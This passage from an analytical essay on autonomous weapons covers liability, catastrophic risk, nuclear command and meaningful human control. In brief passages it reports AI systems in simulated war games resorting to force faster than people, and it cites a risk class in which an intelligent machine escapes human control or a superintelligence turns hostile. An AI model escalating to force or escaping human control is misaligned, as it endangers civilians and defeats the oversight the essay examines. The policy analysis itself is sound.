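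This evidence also counts against the idea of a court, because states that can choose when and how much to pay have little reason to let a court decide for them. Crootof recognises the problem and suggests a tribunal with authority over autonomous weapons alone, which states might fear less than a general court. She also suggests independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" who could sue on behalf of victims whose own governments are unwilling to. But the states that use these weapons would still have to be persuaded to sign a treaty that would make them pay.

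The definition of a war tort is also a problem, because it requires a serious violation of the law of war, and the desert flight probably was not one. Crootof treats the drone's attack on a civilian as the violation, even if the commander could not have expected it. If judges disagreed, her strict liability would apply only when somebody had broken the rules, and it would not cover the farmer killed in the desert. A treaty could solve this by making states pay compensation for any civilian whom an autonomous weapon wrongly selects as a target.

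Strict liability would also make armies more careful only if they paid for lives at something like the rates that courts use at home. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. On the harvest flight, the drone destroys an average of 4.5 tanks and makes two wrongful attacks. If each wrongful attack killed one person, the state would pay $12,000 in compensation for a flight that destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars each, which is too little to change any general's plans.

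If the war itself is illegal, the aggressor may owe compensation for all the harm the war causes, regardless of how a drone picked its target. Since 2024 a Register of Damage, set up under the Council of Europe, has collected claims for losses from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in December 2025 governments signed a convention to create a commission that would decide them. A family who lost someone to an autonomous drone could claim without proving who launched it or what its software had learned. Russia has not agreed to any of this, and it is not yet clear who will pay.

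## Is compensation or punishment after the event enough when the harm could be catastrophic?

Compensation and punishment after the event are not enough when the harm could be catastrophic. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a disaster that far exceeds its assets costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Courts and insurers also learn from small accidents, but some disasters may happen without any small accidents first. It is harder to say how much to do beforehand, because nobody knows how likely the worst cases are, and early rules can stop useful machines as well as dangerous ones.

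In *Criminological Classification of Robots*, a Russian study of the criminal risks of robotics, Begishev (2021) applied Scherer's doubts about after-the-event rules to combat robots but left out an important limit. Begishev wrote that autonomy may make legal regulation in general ineffective, whereas Scherer's doubts were about rules that apply after harm. Scherer thinks the difficulty of controlling a finished machine does not make its development harder to regulate. He is right that a city can refuse to license a robot that nobody would be able to stop.

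### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. But the company expects to pay only 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. A safety measure costing $50 million that removed the risk would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the company would expect to lose $40 million by buying it. Better courts would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the company always loses the case.

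Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point with an AI system that kills a million people. The company's directors may have other reasons to care, since most people don't want to kill anybody or go to prison. But those reasons won't put much pressure on a director who honestly thinks the risk is tiny, and the shareholders can lose only what they invested.

### A thousand robots with one flaw

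Suppose a firm runs a thousand robots, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, the fleet averages about one a day. About 37% of days have none, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million, so the firm could expect such a day about once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose the robots all run the same software, and every fault comes from one flaw that causes failures on one day in a thousand. Each robot is as reliable as before, and the average is still one fault a day, but all thousand robots fail together about once every three years.

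The fleet with the shared flaw will probably look safer at first, because it has a 69% chance of getting through its first year without a fault, while the other fleet would have about 365. Those faults would lead to complaints, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and would give engineers plenty of evidence to work with. With the shared flaw, there is no harm to compensate or punish until the day all the robots fail.

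Most real fleets fall between these extremes, because some faults come from worn parts in one machine and others from code that every machine runs. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A similar fault in armed robots could do more harm.

### How combat robots could cause a catastrophe

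A fleet of armed robots could all make the same mistake at once. Suppose an army releases a thousand copies of the commander's drone after an update that makes them take tractors for tanks. Blanchard and colleagues warn of a related danger, in which one malfunction sets off a chain of unintended attacks. There is good evidence that identical software fails in identical ways. In a small military example from 2003, Patriot batteries mistook the same Navy jet for a missile. But nobody has publicly documented such a failure across a large autonomous fleet. The number of warheads also limits the harm. A thousand small drones could do terrible damage, but they would not destroy a country.

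A worse possibility is that automated weapons start a war between two countries. Suppose a border system shoots at a drone that it has wrongly classified as an attacker. The other side's system locates the launcher and fires at it, and the first country's system automatically fires rockets back. If each response takes five seconds, there will be 24 of them in two minutes, before a minister has had time to intervene.

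The usual example of sudden, large-scale harm from automated systems is the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading briefly wiped close to a trillion dollars off American shares. Most of the value returned within about half an hour. Exchanges can also halt trading when prices move too fast, but hostile armies have no shared authority that could halt a battle. Scherer notes that people cannot reverse every automated mistake the way they can, at least in theory, cancel a trade.

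There is also some evidence from simulations. In *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion with two former American officials, Schneider raises the finding that AI systems in simulated war games are quicker to use force than people. This is a reason not to let such systems decide on military action, but the results depend on how the researchers set up the game, and a chatbot playing a president is very different from an autonomous gun guarding a border. No war is known to have started through the interaction of autonomous weapons.

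Someone could also use autonomous drones to deliberately kill large numbers of civilians. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians with drones around Kherson in Ukraine. Those drones had human pilots. If software replaced the pilots, a few people could attempt a massacre that now requires hundreds of people willing to kill. Many of the parts already exist, including cheap aircraft and software that recognises objects, but there is no public record of a mass attack of this kind, and defences such as nets, jamming and guns might stop much of it. Foreseeability would hardly matter in such a case, because whoever released the drones would intend the deaths. The difficulty would be finding and arresting that person, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to win the war or die in it.

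Autonomous systems could cause the most destruction through nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, the system left the last step to a small crew in a bunker. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false, whereas a machine programmed to rely on the satellites would have passed it on.

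False alarms are well documented, but the effect of adding AI to nuclear systems is not. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) concedes that the discussion is "largely speculative", because nuclear systems are secret and people understand AI models poorly. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work, though they mention some work on using AI to protect nuclear communications from hackers.

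### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

A ban is the simplest of these rules, because nobody has to predict a particular accident to enforce it. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army was known to have used them in battle. A ban works well for a weapon that is dangerous whenever anybody uses it, but poorly for most robots, because the same machine may be safe at sea and dangerous on a farm.

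A licensing authority can set conditions that deal directly with shared flaws. Suppose a city requires the owner of a thousand delivery robots to install each update on ten of them and wait a week before updating the rest. If a new flaw appears within the week, it affects ten robots instead of a thousand. This does not help with a flaw that appears only on the first icy morning of winter. The city could also require half the robots to run software from a different supplier, so that a single flaw would affect at most half of them if the suppliers made different mistakes. But the suppliers may make the same mistakes. In a well-known 1986 experiment, programmers who worked separately made the same errors more often than chance would explain, and networks trained on the same pictures could have the same problem.

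Licensing works less well for armies, because the state would be licensing itself.

Lawmakers can also sort machines into risk classes and apply stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. The European Union does this for civilian AI, but its AI Act does not extend to military systems. Begishev proposes four classes for robots:

- *Minor* risks include a chatbot that gets at private data of little value.
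- *Substantial* risks include software failures that disrupt an essential service.
- *High* risks come mostly from new weapons and military robots, and their developers often know about them in advance.
- *Critical* risks threaten people or nature directly, as when an intelligent machine escapes human control. His most extreme example is a hypothetical superintelligence that becomes conscious and hostile. He thinks prevention has to come first for such risks because people may be unable to overcome them later.

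Begishev also ranks the danger of robots by their purpose. He puts combat robots at the top because people program them for force and destruction. Police robots also rank high, as a danger to life. Surgical robots rank in the middle, and household, educational and scientific robots rank near the bottom.

This ranking is a reasonable first guess, but he does not support it with accident figures, and a robot's purpose is a poor guide to how many copies share its software. A million household robots that all turned on the gas one night would do more harm than one armed drone. His risk matrix has a more serious weakness, because he combines severity with probability and concludes that a lower probability means a lower class of immediate risk. The matrix could therefore put a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster in a lower class than a near-certain accident costing $1 million, although the expected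 cost of the disaster is a thousand times greater.

Blanchard and colleagues offer a better method for autonomous weapons, adapted from the one that the UN's climate panel uses. They look at how four things interact, which for the commander's flight over harvest fields would be:

| Part of the risk | In the harvest flight |
|---|---|
| Hazard: what could do the harm | A drone with a warhead that sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks |
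| Exposure: who or what is within its reach | About 200 civilian vehicles and their drivers |
| Vulnerability: how easily it could hurt them | Farmers have no shelter and cannot put off the harvest |
| Response: what people have done to limit the harm | A two-hour time limit and perhaps a warning |

They then compare the size of the risk with the community's "risk appetite", meaning how much risk it will accept in pursuit of its aims. This sets a threshold for banning the weapon, allowing it on conditions or allowing it generally. On this approach, a very unpredictable machine might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. They also assess how good the evidence behind each estimate is, which is useful because a 1% error rate looks the same in a matrix whether it is based on 30 flights or 30,000.

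The weak point is the risk appetite, because the commander's government benefits from the drone while the farmer bears the danger, and they are unlikely to accept the same threshold. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum with many kinds of members to decide, but they admit that defining a global community that could do so is difficult.

### Insurance on the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance can correct part of the first calculation. Suppose the company worth $1 billion must also carry $5 billion of cover. An insurer that knew the risk would charge at least 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, and the company would still expect to lose $10 million of its own. Removing the risk would now save it $60 million, so it would pay $50 million for the safety measure. Insurance that covers only part of the harm can therefore change the decision. But the insurer has to know whether the company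 has removed the risk, and with learned software that nobody fully understands, it might charge the same premium either way.

Nuclear power is the usual model for compensating catastrophic harm. Many countries make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable for an accident and require it to carry insurance. Victims claim against the operator alone, so they don't have to find out whether a pump maker or an engineer caused the leak. In return, the law often caps the operator's liability, and the state may cover some of the rest. American reactor owners must also contribute to a common fund after a serious accident at any reactor, which gives each owner a reason to care whether the others operate safely.

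After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, compensation ran into trillions of yen, but the plant's compulsory insurance was ¥120 billion, and the operator could not pay without the Japanese state's support. A cap on liability also brings back the original problem, because the operator has no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

A fund like the American one could work for large fleets of delivery robots, whose makers could inspect one another's safety procedures. It is a poor fit for small developers. Scherer points out that the great dangers of the twentieth century, including nuclear power, needed expensive and visible plants, so regulators knew who was responsible and where to find them. With software, they often don't. The model also fails in war, because the nuclear liability treaties generally excuse the operator when armed conflict causes the accident, and ordinary insurers also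 exclude war.

### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another way to deal with harm that a company could never pay for. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters, so courts should make companies pay for the risk before a disaster happens. If an AI system causes a smaller injury that the company can pay for, and the same conduct also risked a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk.

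Suppose the company has only a one in 100,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, of which the company expects to pay $10,000. If the same carelessness has a 1% chance of causing a small accident, a court could make up the missing $990,000 by awarding $99 million in punitive damages when one happens, because 1% of $99 million is $990,000. The company can afford that award, so the prospect of paying it gives the company a reason to spend up to about $1 million on safety.

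Punitive damages alone would not work for the larger risk. With a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm, the expected harm beyond what the company could pay is $990 million. Even if a small accident had a 10% chance, the award would have to be $9.9 billion, nearly ten times what the company is worth. Weil therefore combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance. According to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's notice of a talk he gave at Harvard, the required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

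American courts might also resist such awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small accident cost $1 million, a $99 million award would be 99 times the compensation. Weil's supporters could reply that judges may also consider the harm that the conduct might have caused, but the jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

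The proposal also depends on small accidents coming first. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that it deters large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. The proposal would do nothing about the thousand robots that share one flaw. A company that feared enormous damages after a small accident would have more reason to hide the accident.

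Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments bring in proper regulation. He replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the full cost. His argument is stronger for dangers that emerge gradually, because a regulator may know less than the company about which precautions are worth the money, but theirs is stronger for sudden disasters. Neither approach does much about armies, which are usually immune from liability.

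### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

Some nuclear-armed governments have promised that people will remain in charge of nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France said so in a joint document in 2022. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, October 2026) reported that India had told the UN it supports the same principle.

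These are political statements, not treaties, and governments have found it hard to go further. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) called for more than a human making the final decision. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution does not bind states.

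According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 44 abstained and nine voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Three of those nine had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the decision to launch. One likely reason they still opposed the resolution is that it covers more than their promise, which leaves them free to automate the satellites and software that warn their leaders of an attack. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, but suggests it still gives governments a place to continue the discussion. A broader resolution on military AI passed its committee stage by 166 votes to five, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use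 of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed that one too.

Little changed in 2026. The review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In November Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the full text of their agreement, does not mention AI or human control. It says that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and it stresses the immunity of state officials. Punishment after the event is therefore no more likely to reach the people who command the largest arsenals.

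In December the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported that all nine boycotted the meeting.

Even if every government kept a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans, a risk would remain, because a president with ten minutes to decide may simply trust what the computer shows. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* therefore proposes that governments agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch, as regulators do for accidents at nuclear power stations, and assess the whole system against that limit, including its people and its ordinary software.

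Small annual risks add up. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 0.1% chance of an accidental launch every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.999^900, or about 59%. With a numerical limit, governments could tell whether a risk that sounds small is small enough, but compliance would be very hard to check. Engineers at a power station can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable figure for how a learned warning system would behave in its first real crisis. Governments would also have to trust one another's secret calculations.

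### Loss of control in laws on general AI

Lawmakers have started to treat loss of control as a danger in its own right, but mainly for the most capable general AI models. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both from 2025, address it. Broadly, the Californian law requires large developers to report incidents in which a loss of control has injured or killed somebody. The voluntary European code puts more weight on assessing the danger before release.

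Most combat robots fall outside such rules because the companies that make them are not training the largest models, and the pharmacy's robot would probably fall outside them too. But the reporting requirement is worth copying for robots, especially if owners also had to report near misses. Aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions because these are much more common than crashes. If a delivery robot ignored its stop button for ten seconds and hit nobody, no victim would sue, and a regulator might hear of it only if the law required a report. Reporting would still give no warning of a flaw that appears across a whole fleet at once, because there would be no earlier incidents to report.

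### The case against acting early

Critics are right that most of these scenarios are speculative. Some of the best-known come from films, and a writer can make any new machine sound dangerous by imagining a million of them out of control. A government that regulated every imaginable danger would have no money or attention left for real dangers.

But the absence of a disaster so far is weaker evidence than it sounds. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in those 77 years no accidental launch has started a war. By the same rule that applies to clean test records, this shows with 95% confidence only that the risk has been below about 4% a year. The true figure may be a thousand times lower. Critics and supporters of early rules are both guessing within that range, and AI may be raising or lowering the risk.

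Early rules can also delay machines that would save lives. *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, from the UN information office UNRIC, describes how decision-support software might help commanders judge whether an attack would be disproportionate, and how AI could speed up the detection of violations. If a new machine would save 1,000 lives a year and licensing delays it by two years, 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. The delay is justified only if it prevents an equal expected loss, for example by removing a 1% risk of a disaster that kills 200,000 people. Regulators can rarely estimate that 1% well, so they should prefer conditions that do little harm if the fear proves unfounded. For example, staged updates delay a good machine by a week, whereas a ban may delay it for decades.

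Scherer expected many firms to move AI development offshore if regulation at home became too intrusive. This is less of a worry for delivery robots, because a city can regulate whatever drives on its own pavements, but it is a serious one for weapons, because a state that gives up autonomous drones still has to face an enemy that has them.

Verifying a ban is even harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that needs a pilot to choose its target may look exactly like one that does not, and an army can turn one into the other with a software update. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. Recovered drones can provide some evidence, such as the missing radios in the V2U drones that Ukraine recovered. A treaty could therefore rely on things inspectors can see, such as the size of warheads,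 the number of drones in a launcher or working radio links, although a drone with a radio can still attack without using it.

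## What would human control over a combat robot require?

Human control requires at least one person who understands what the robot may do in a particular place and can limit or stop it. People disagree about whether that person must also approve each attack or need only decide before launch where the robot goes and what it may hit.

Control appeals to people who worry about unpredictable weapons because it doesn't depend on predicting the mistake. If a drone cannot leave a valley, it cannot attack a tractor in the next one, whatever has gone wrong in its software. Control also keeps someone responsible, since a court can ask the officer who chose the valley why she chose it. But an arrangement can provide one of these benefits without the other. A timer that shuts a drone down after an hour protects farmers even if nobody can find out who set it. A court can blame an operator who had a stop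 button but no time to press it, even though that operator could not have protected anyone.

### Approval, veto and control before launch

Soldiers distinguish a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine finds a target and waits for a person to approve the attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor vetoes the attack. With a human out of the loop, a person sets limits before launch and the machine then finds and attacks targets on its own, as the commander's drone did.

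A weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack is not a combat robot in the ICRC's sense, because a person selects every target. A law that required such approval would therefore ban combat robots, but armies could still use drones that find targets and attack only after a person approves.

Human approval takes time. Suppose one operator handles 50 drones and spends 30 seconds on each request. If all 50 drones send requests at once, the last is answered after 25 minutes, by which time a lorry moving at 30 kilometres an hour has gone 12.5 kilometres. Answering every request within two minutes would take 13 operators. Even if requests arrive steadily, with each drone finding a possible target every ten minutes, five arrive each minute and the operator can answer only two. To keep up, he would have to cut each check to 12 seconds.

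When the machine is usually right, an operator spends less time vetoing attacks than approving them. But if he falls behind, attacks he can only veto go ahead, while attacks that need his approval wait. If five drones announce attacks at the same moment with ten seconds' warning, and a proper check takes ten seconds, four attacks go ahead unchecked. A veto suits a warship's missile defences, where targets are few and waiting may be fatal, much better than it suits drones over farmland.

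| | Approval of each attack | Supervision with a veto | Control only before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed during the flight | Enough to examine every target | Enough to notice a mistake and stop it before impact | None |
| Radio link | Needed for every attack, usually with video | Needed throughout the flight | Not needed |
| If the operator has too much to do | Attacks wait | Attacks go ahead | No effect after launch |
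| If the enemy jams the link | No attacks | Attacks go ahead, unless the designers prevent it | No effect |

Designers can prevent this by building a drone that attacks only while it receives a "continue" signal, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of a dead man's handle. The farmer is then safe when the link fails, but the enemy can protect his tanks by jamming the signal.

Very slow machines are also hard to supervise, as *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) points out. An underwater vehicle may cruise at a few knots for a long time with nothing happening, and nobody can stay attentive throughout. Devitt describes an Australian uncrewed boat, the Bluebottle, that sails itself until it needs a person, for example to avoid a collision, and then switches to remote operation. This uses human attention well, but it depends on the machine detecting that something is odd. A drone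 that had confidently classified a tractor as a tank would not alert its operator.

### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. The phrase includes "meaningful" because a person can press a button without controlling anything that matters, though Devitt notes that some people ask why "control" needs the adjective.

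Akkus (2020) thinks, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, that control is meaningful only if a human is responsible for selecting the target and deciding to strike, and that a weapon should be incapable of doing either without human input. This strict rule is clear, but it would also forbid the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles, even though those guns rarely endanger civilians on the open sea.

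The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more flexible account in 2018 with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Tracing requires that whatever the system does be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible.

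The commander wants to stop tanks and spare farmers, so her drone meets the tracking condition only if it responds differently to the two. It does so while it can tell them apart by shape and heat, but fails when it meets a tractor with a raised loader. A buried mine is predictable but fails the condition completely, because it explodes no matter who steps on it. Tracing can also fail, as it did in 2003 when Patriot crews launched missiles without understanding how their software could go wrong.

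Neither condition depends on whether a person approves or watches the attack, so an approved attack can fail both, and an unwatched one could in principle meet both. This is the account's main strength, but it also makes the account hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a drone has a radio, but would struggle to check whether its user understands it well enough. The tracking condition also needs some outside standard for which reasons count. A ruthless general might accept the deaths of two farmers for every tank destroyed, and attacks by a drone that followed his reasons would still be unlawful.

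### Limits a commander can set

People who draft rules mostly try to ensure control by setting specific limits. Since 2021 the ICRC has urged governments to restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of autonomous attacks. Others add a ban on learning during a mission and some way of making the weapon harmless.

A limit on the types of target restricts what the commander may order the drone to attack, but it doesn't make the drone better at recognising those targets. A drone whose software mistakes tractors for tanks can still attack a tractor when ordered to attack only tanks. The limit works best when the permitted targets give off a signal that few civilian objects share. For example, a missile that homes in on air defence radar is unlikely to mistake a tractor for its target.

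A smaller area puts fewer farmers within the robot's reach, but also fewer tanks. If both are spread evenly, cutting the commander's area from 100 square kilometres to 25 reduces expected wrongful attacks and expected hits on tanks by three quarters each, so the share of attacks that go wrong stays the same. A smaller area lowers that share only if she knows something about where the tanks or farmers will be, such as which road the tanks will take or which fields the farmers have finished harvesting.

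Time limits matter because information about an area becomes outdated. If a reconnaissance flight finds the area empty and civilian vehicles then arrive at random, one every 40 minutes on average, the chance that at least one has arrived after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/40). This is 31% after 15 minutes and 95% after two hours, so a commander who launches a two-hour flight is relying on information that will almost certainly be wrong before the flight ends. But even a short flight endangers a farmer who is already there if nobody checked the area before launch.

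A cap on the number of attacks limits the number of mistakes. Over harvest fields, the commander's drone would make 4.5 correct attacks and two wrongful ones on average. With only one missile it could not attack two tractors, but if it meets vehicles in random order, the chance that its single attack hits a civilian vehicle is still 2 in 6.5, or about 31%. The cap also has to cover the whole operation, because an army could otherwise launch a thousand drones with one missile each.

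A ban on learning during a mission means that a drone flies with the same software the army's engineers tested. The army gives up little by accepting this limit, since much of the software in today's weapons doesn't learn in use anyway. The ban doesn't fix mistakes the engineers missed, and it stops a drone from adapting when the enemy introduces a new decoy.

Deactivating a weapon by command requires a communication link and someone paying attention. Self-neutralisation requires neither, because a timer or an exhausted battery makes the weapon harmless. In the 1996 landmine rules, governments accepted that up to 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but they required a backup to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. A similar rule for drones would protect people who find one months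 later, but not people it attacks during its flight.

### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper of August 2018, the American government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that human judgment means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, though they need not control it manually.

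Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for not clarifying this wording. Flexibility is reasonable because a ship's gun and a drone over farmland need different amounts of supervision. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the rule.

The procedural rules are firmer. Testers must establish that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. If its operation changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Some weapons also need approval from three of the department's most senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review if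 the military need is urgent.

Semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised ones that defend ships and bases, generally do not need the senior review. People often mistake these exemptions for a list of what is allowed. The 2012 policy required senior approval for lethal fully autonomous weapons, but *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) described it as limiting fully autonomous weapons to non-lethal force. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

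The commander's drone would probably need the review, though much depends on how the army describes it. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If the commander said she had selected "the armoured column on the northern road", her army might argue that the drone was semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating such definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, would also count software as a weapon if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This seems sensible, because one flaw in a program that picks targets for a hundred pilots can do more damage than a single drone can.

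The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of the Pentagon's 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but on 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

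The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires military AI to be controllable. It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor how it works and its results, and can correct it when necessary. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out the commander's drone if its software counts as AI, since nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. The Pentagon could reply that its engineers will study the results and make corrections before the next flight, but on that reading almost any weapon is controllable.

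American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, describes a revision approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. The revised doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Some members of Congress want human control required by law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

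### Is an approval button control?

In September 2026 the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. Automation bias, which also affected the Patriot crews, makes this harder.

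Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, tried to measure how much such a person contributes. They distinguish an operator's role responsibility, meaning the duties that his employer gives him, from his causal responsibility, meaning his actual influence on what happens. An operator may have heavy duties and hardly any influence. Their ResQu measure (short for "responsibility quantification") estimates the influence using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an event that is certain has none. In its simplest form, the measure is

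human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know everything the automated part did. If the machine's output settles the outcome, nothing remains and the human share is zero. If knowing the output tells us nothing about the outcome, the share is 100%.

To see how this works, imagine a system that recommends attacking half of the vehicles it sees, with an operator who never attacks without a recommendation. If he rejects one recommendation in 20, the outcome is uncertain only when the system recommends an attack, and the uncertainty is then 0.29 bits. Averaged over all vehicles, that is 0.14 bits. The total uncertainty about whether an attack happens is almost exactly one bit, so the operator's share is about 14%. The same calculation gives these results:

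| Recommendations the operator rejects | His share in the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% |
| 1 in 5 | 37% |

Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people carry out major functions, and that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading. This warning is useful, but an operator with a small share may still be worth having. For example, an operator whose share is only 4% is worth having if his one rejection in a hundred saves a school bus.

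The measure also does not account for whether the operator was right. On this simple version, an operator who rejected a fifth of the recommendations at random would score 37%, the same as one who rejected the fifth that were tractors. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model assumes stable conditions and analysts who know the abilities of both the person and the machine. It also leaves out time, which the operator with 50 drones lacks most. The measure is probably most useful to a buyer comparing two designs. An operator who sees only the label "tank, 97%" has no independent information and will have little influence, whereas one with a separate camera view might have a lot.

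An army could test whether approval is nominal by occasionally feeding operators false recommendations and counting how many they catch. Airport security managers do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. If an operator caught only one false target in ten, rather than nine, the army would know that his approval was a poor safeguard and that it needed more operators, fewer drones or better displays.

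### When nobody can reach the drone

Jamming can prevent a human operator from approving or vetoing an attack. Military officials reply that a commander who chooses the target type, the area and the time before launch has already exercised control, and that armies have always worked this way. Devitt notes that armies have controlled weapons through software for more than 40 years. An artillery officer can't call back a shell either, but she is still considered to be in control of her gun.

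The reply is right about the shell, which lands within a minute or so, close to the point the officer chose, while her information is still fresh. A drone that searches for two hours relies on information that is going out of date, and it chooses the point of impact itself. Limits set before launch therefore give the commander real control over a ten-minute flight across fields that somebody has just checked. Over harvest fields that nobody has checked, they determine where mistakes will happen but do little to prevent them.

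Devitt proposes that decisions before launch could be made more carefully with an "advance control directive", similar to the advance care directive in which a patient records which treatments she wants if she later becomes unable to decide. It would record which actions commanders authorise an autonomous system to take when events move too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow. People with the authority to decide would write it in consultation with experts and without time pressure, after working with the system in training and trials. They would use simulations that slow down fast engagements, so that they could examine each decision, and speed up slow patrols, so that they did not get bored.

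The directive for the commander's drone might allow attacks on armoured vehicles between two and four o'clock, provided that a flight in the previous half hour had found no farm machinery. It might also order the drone to land in a particular field if satellite navigation failed. The directive would help a court by showing what its drafters had considered and who had signed it. If it did not mention the harvest, investigators would know whom to question about the omission.

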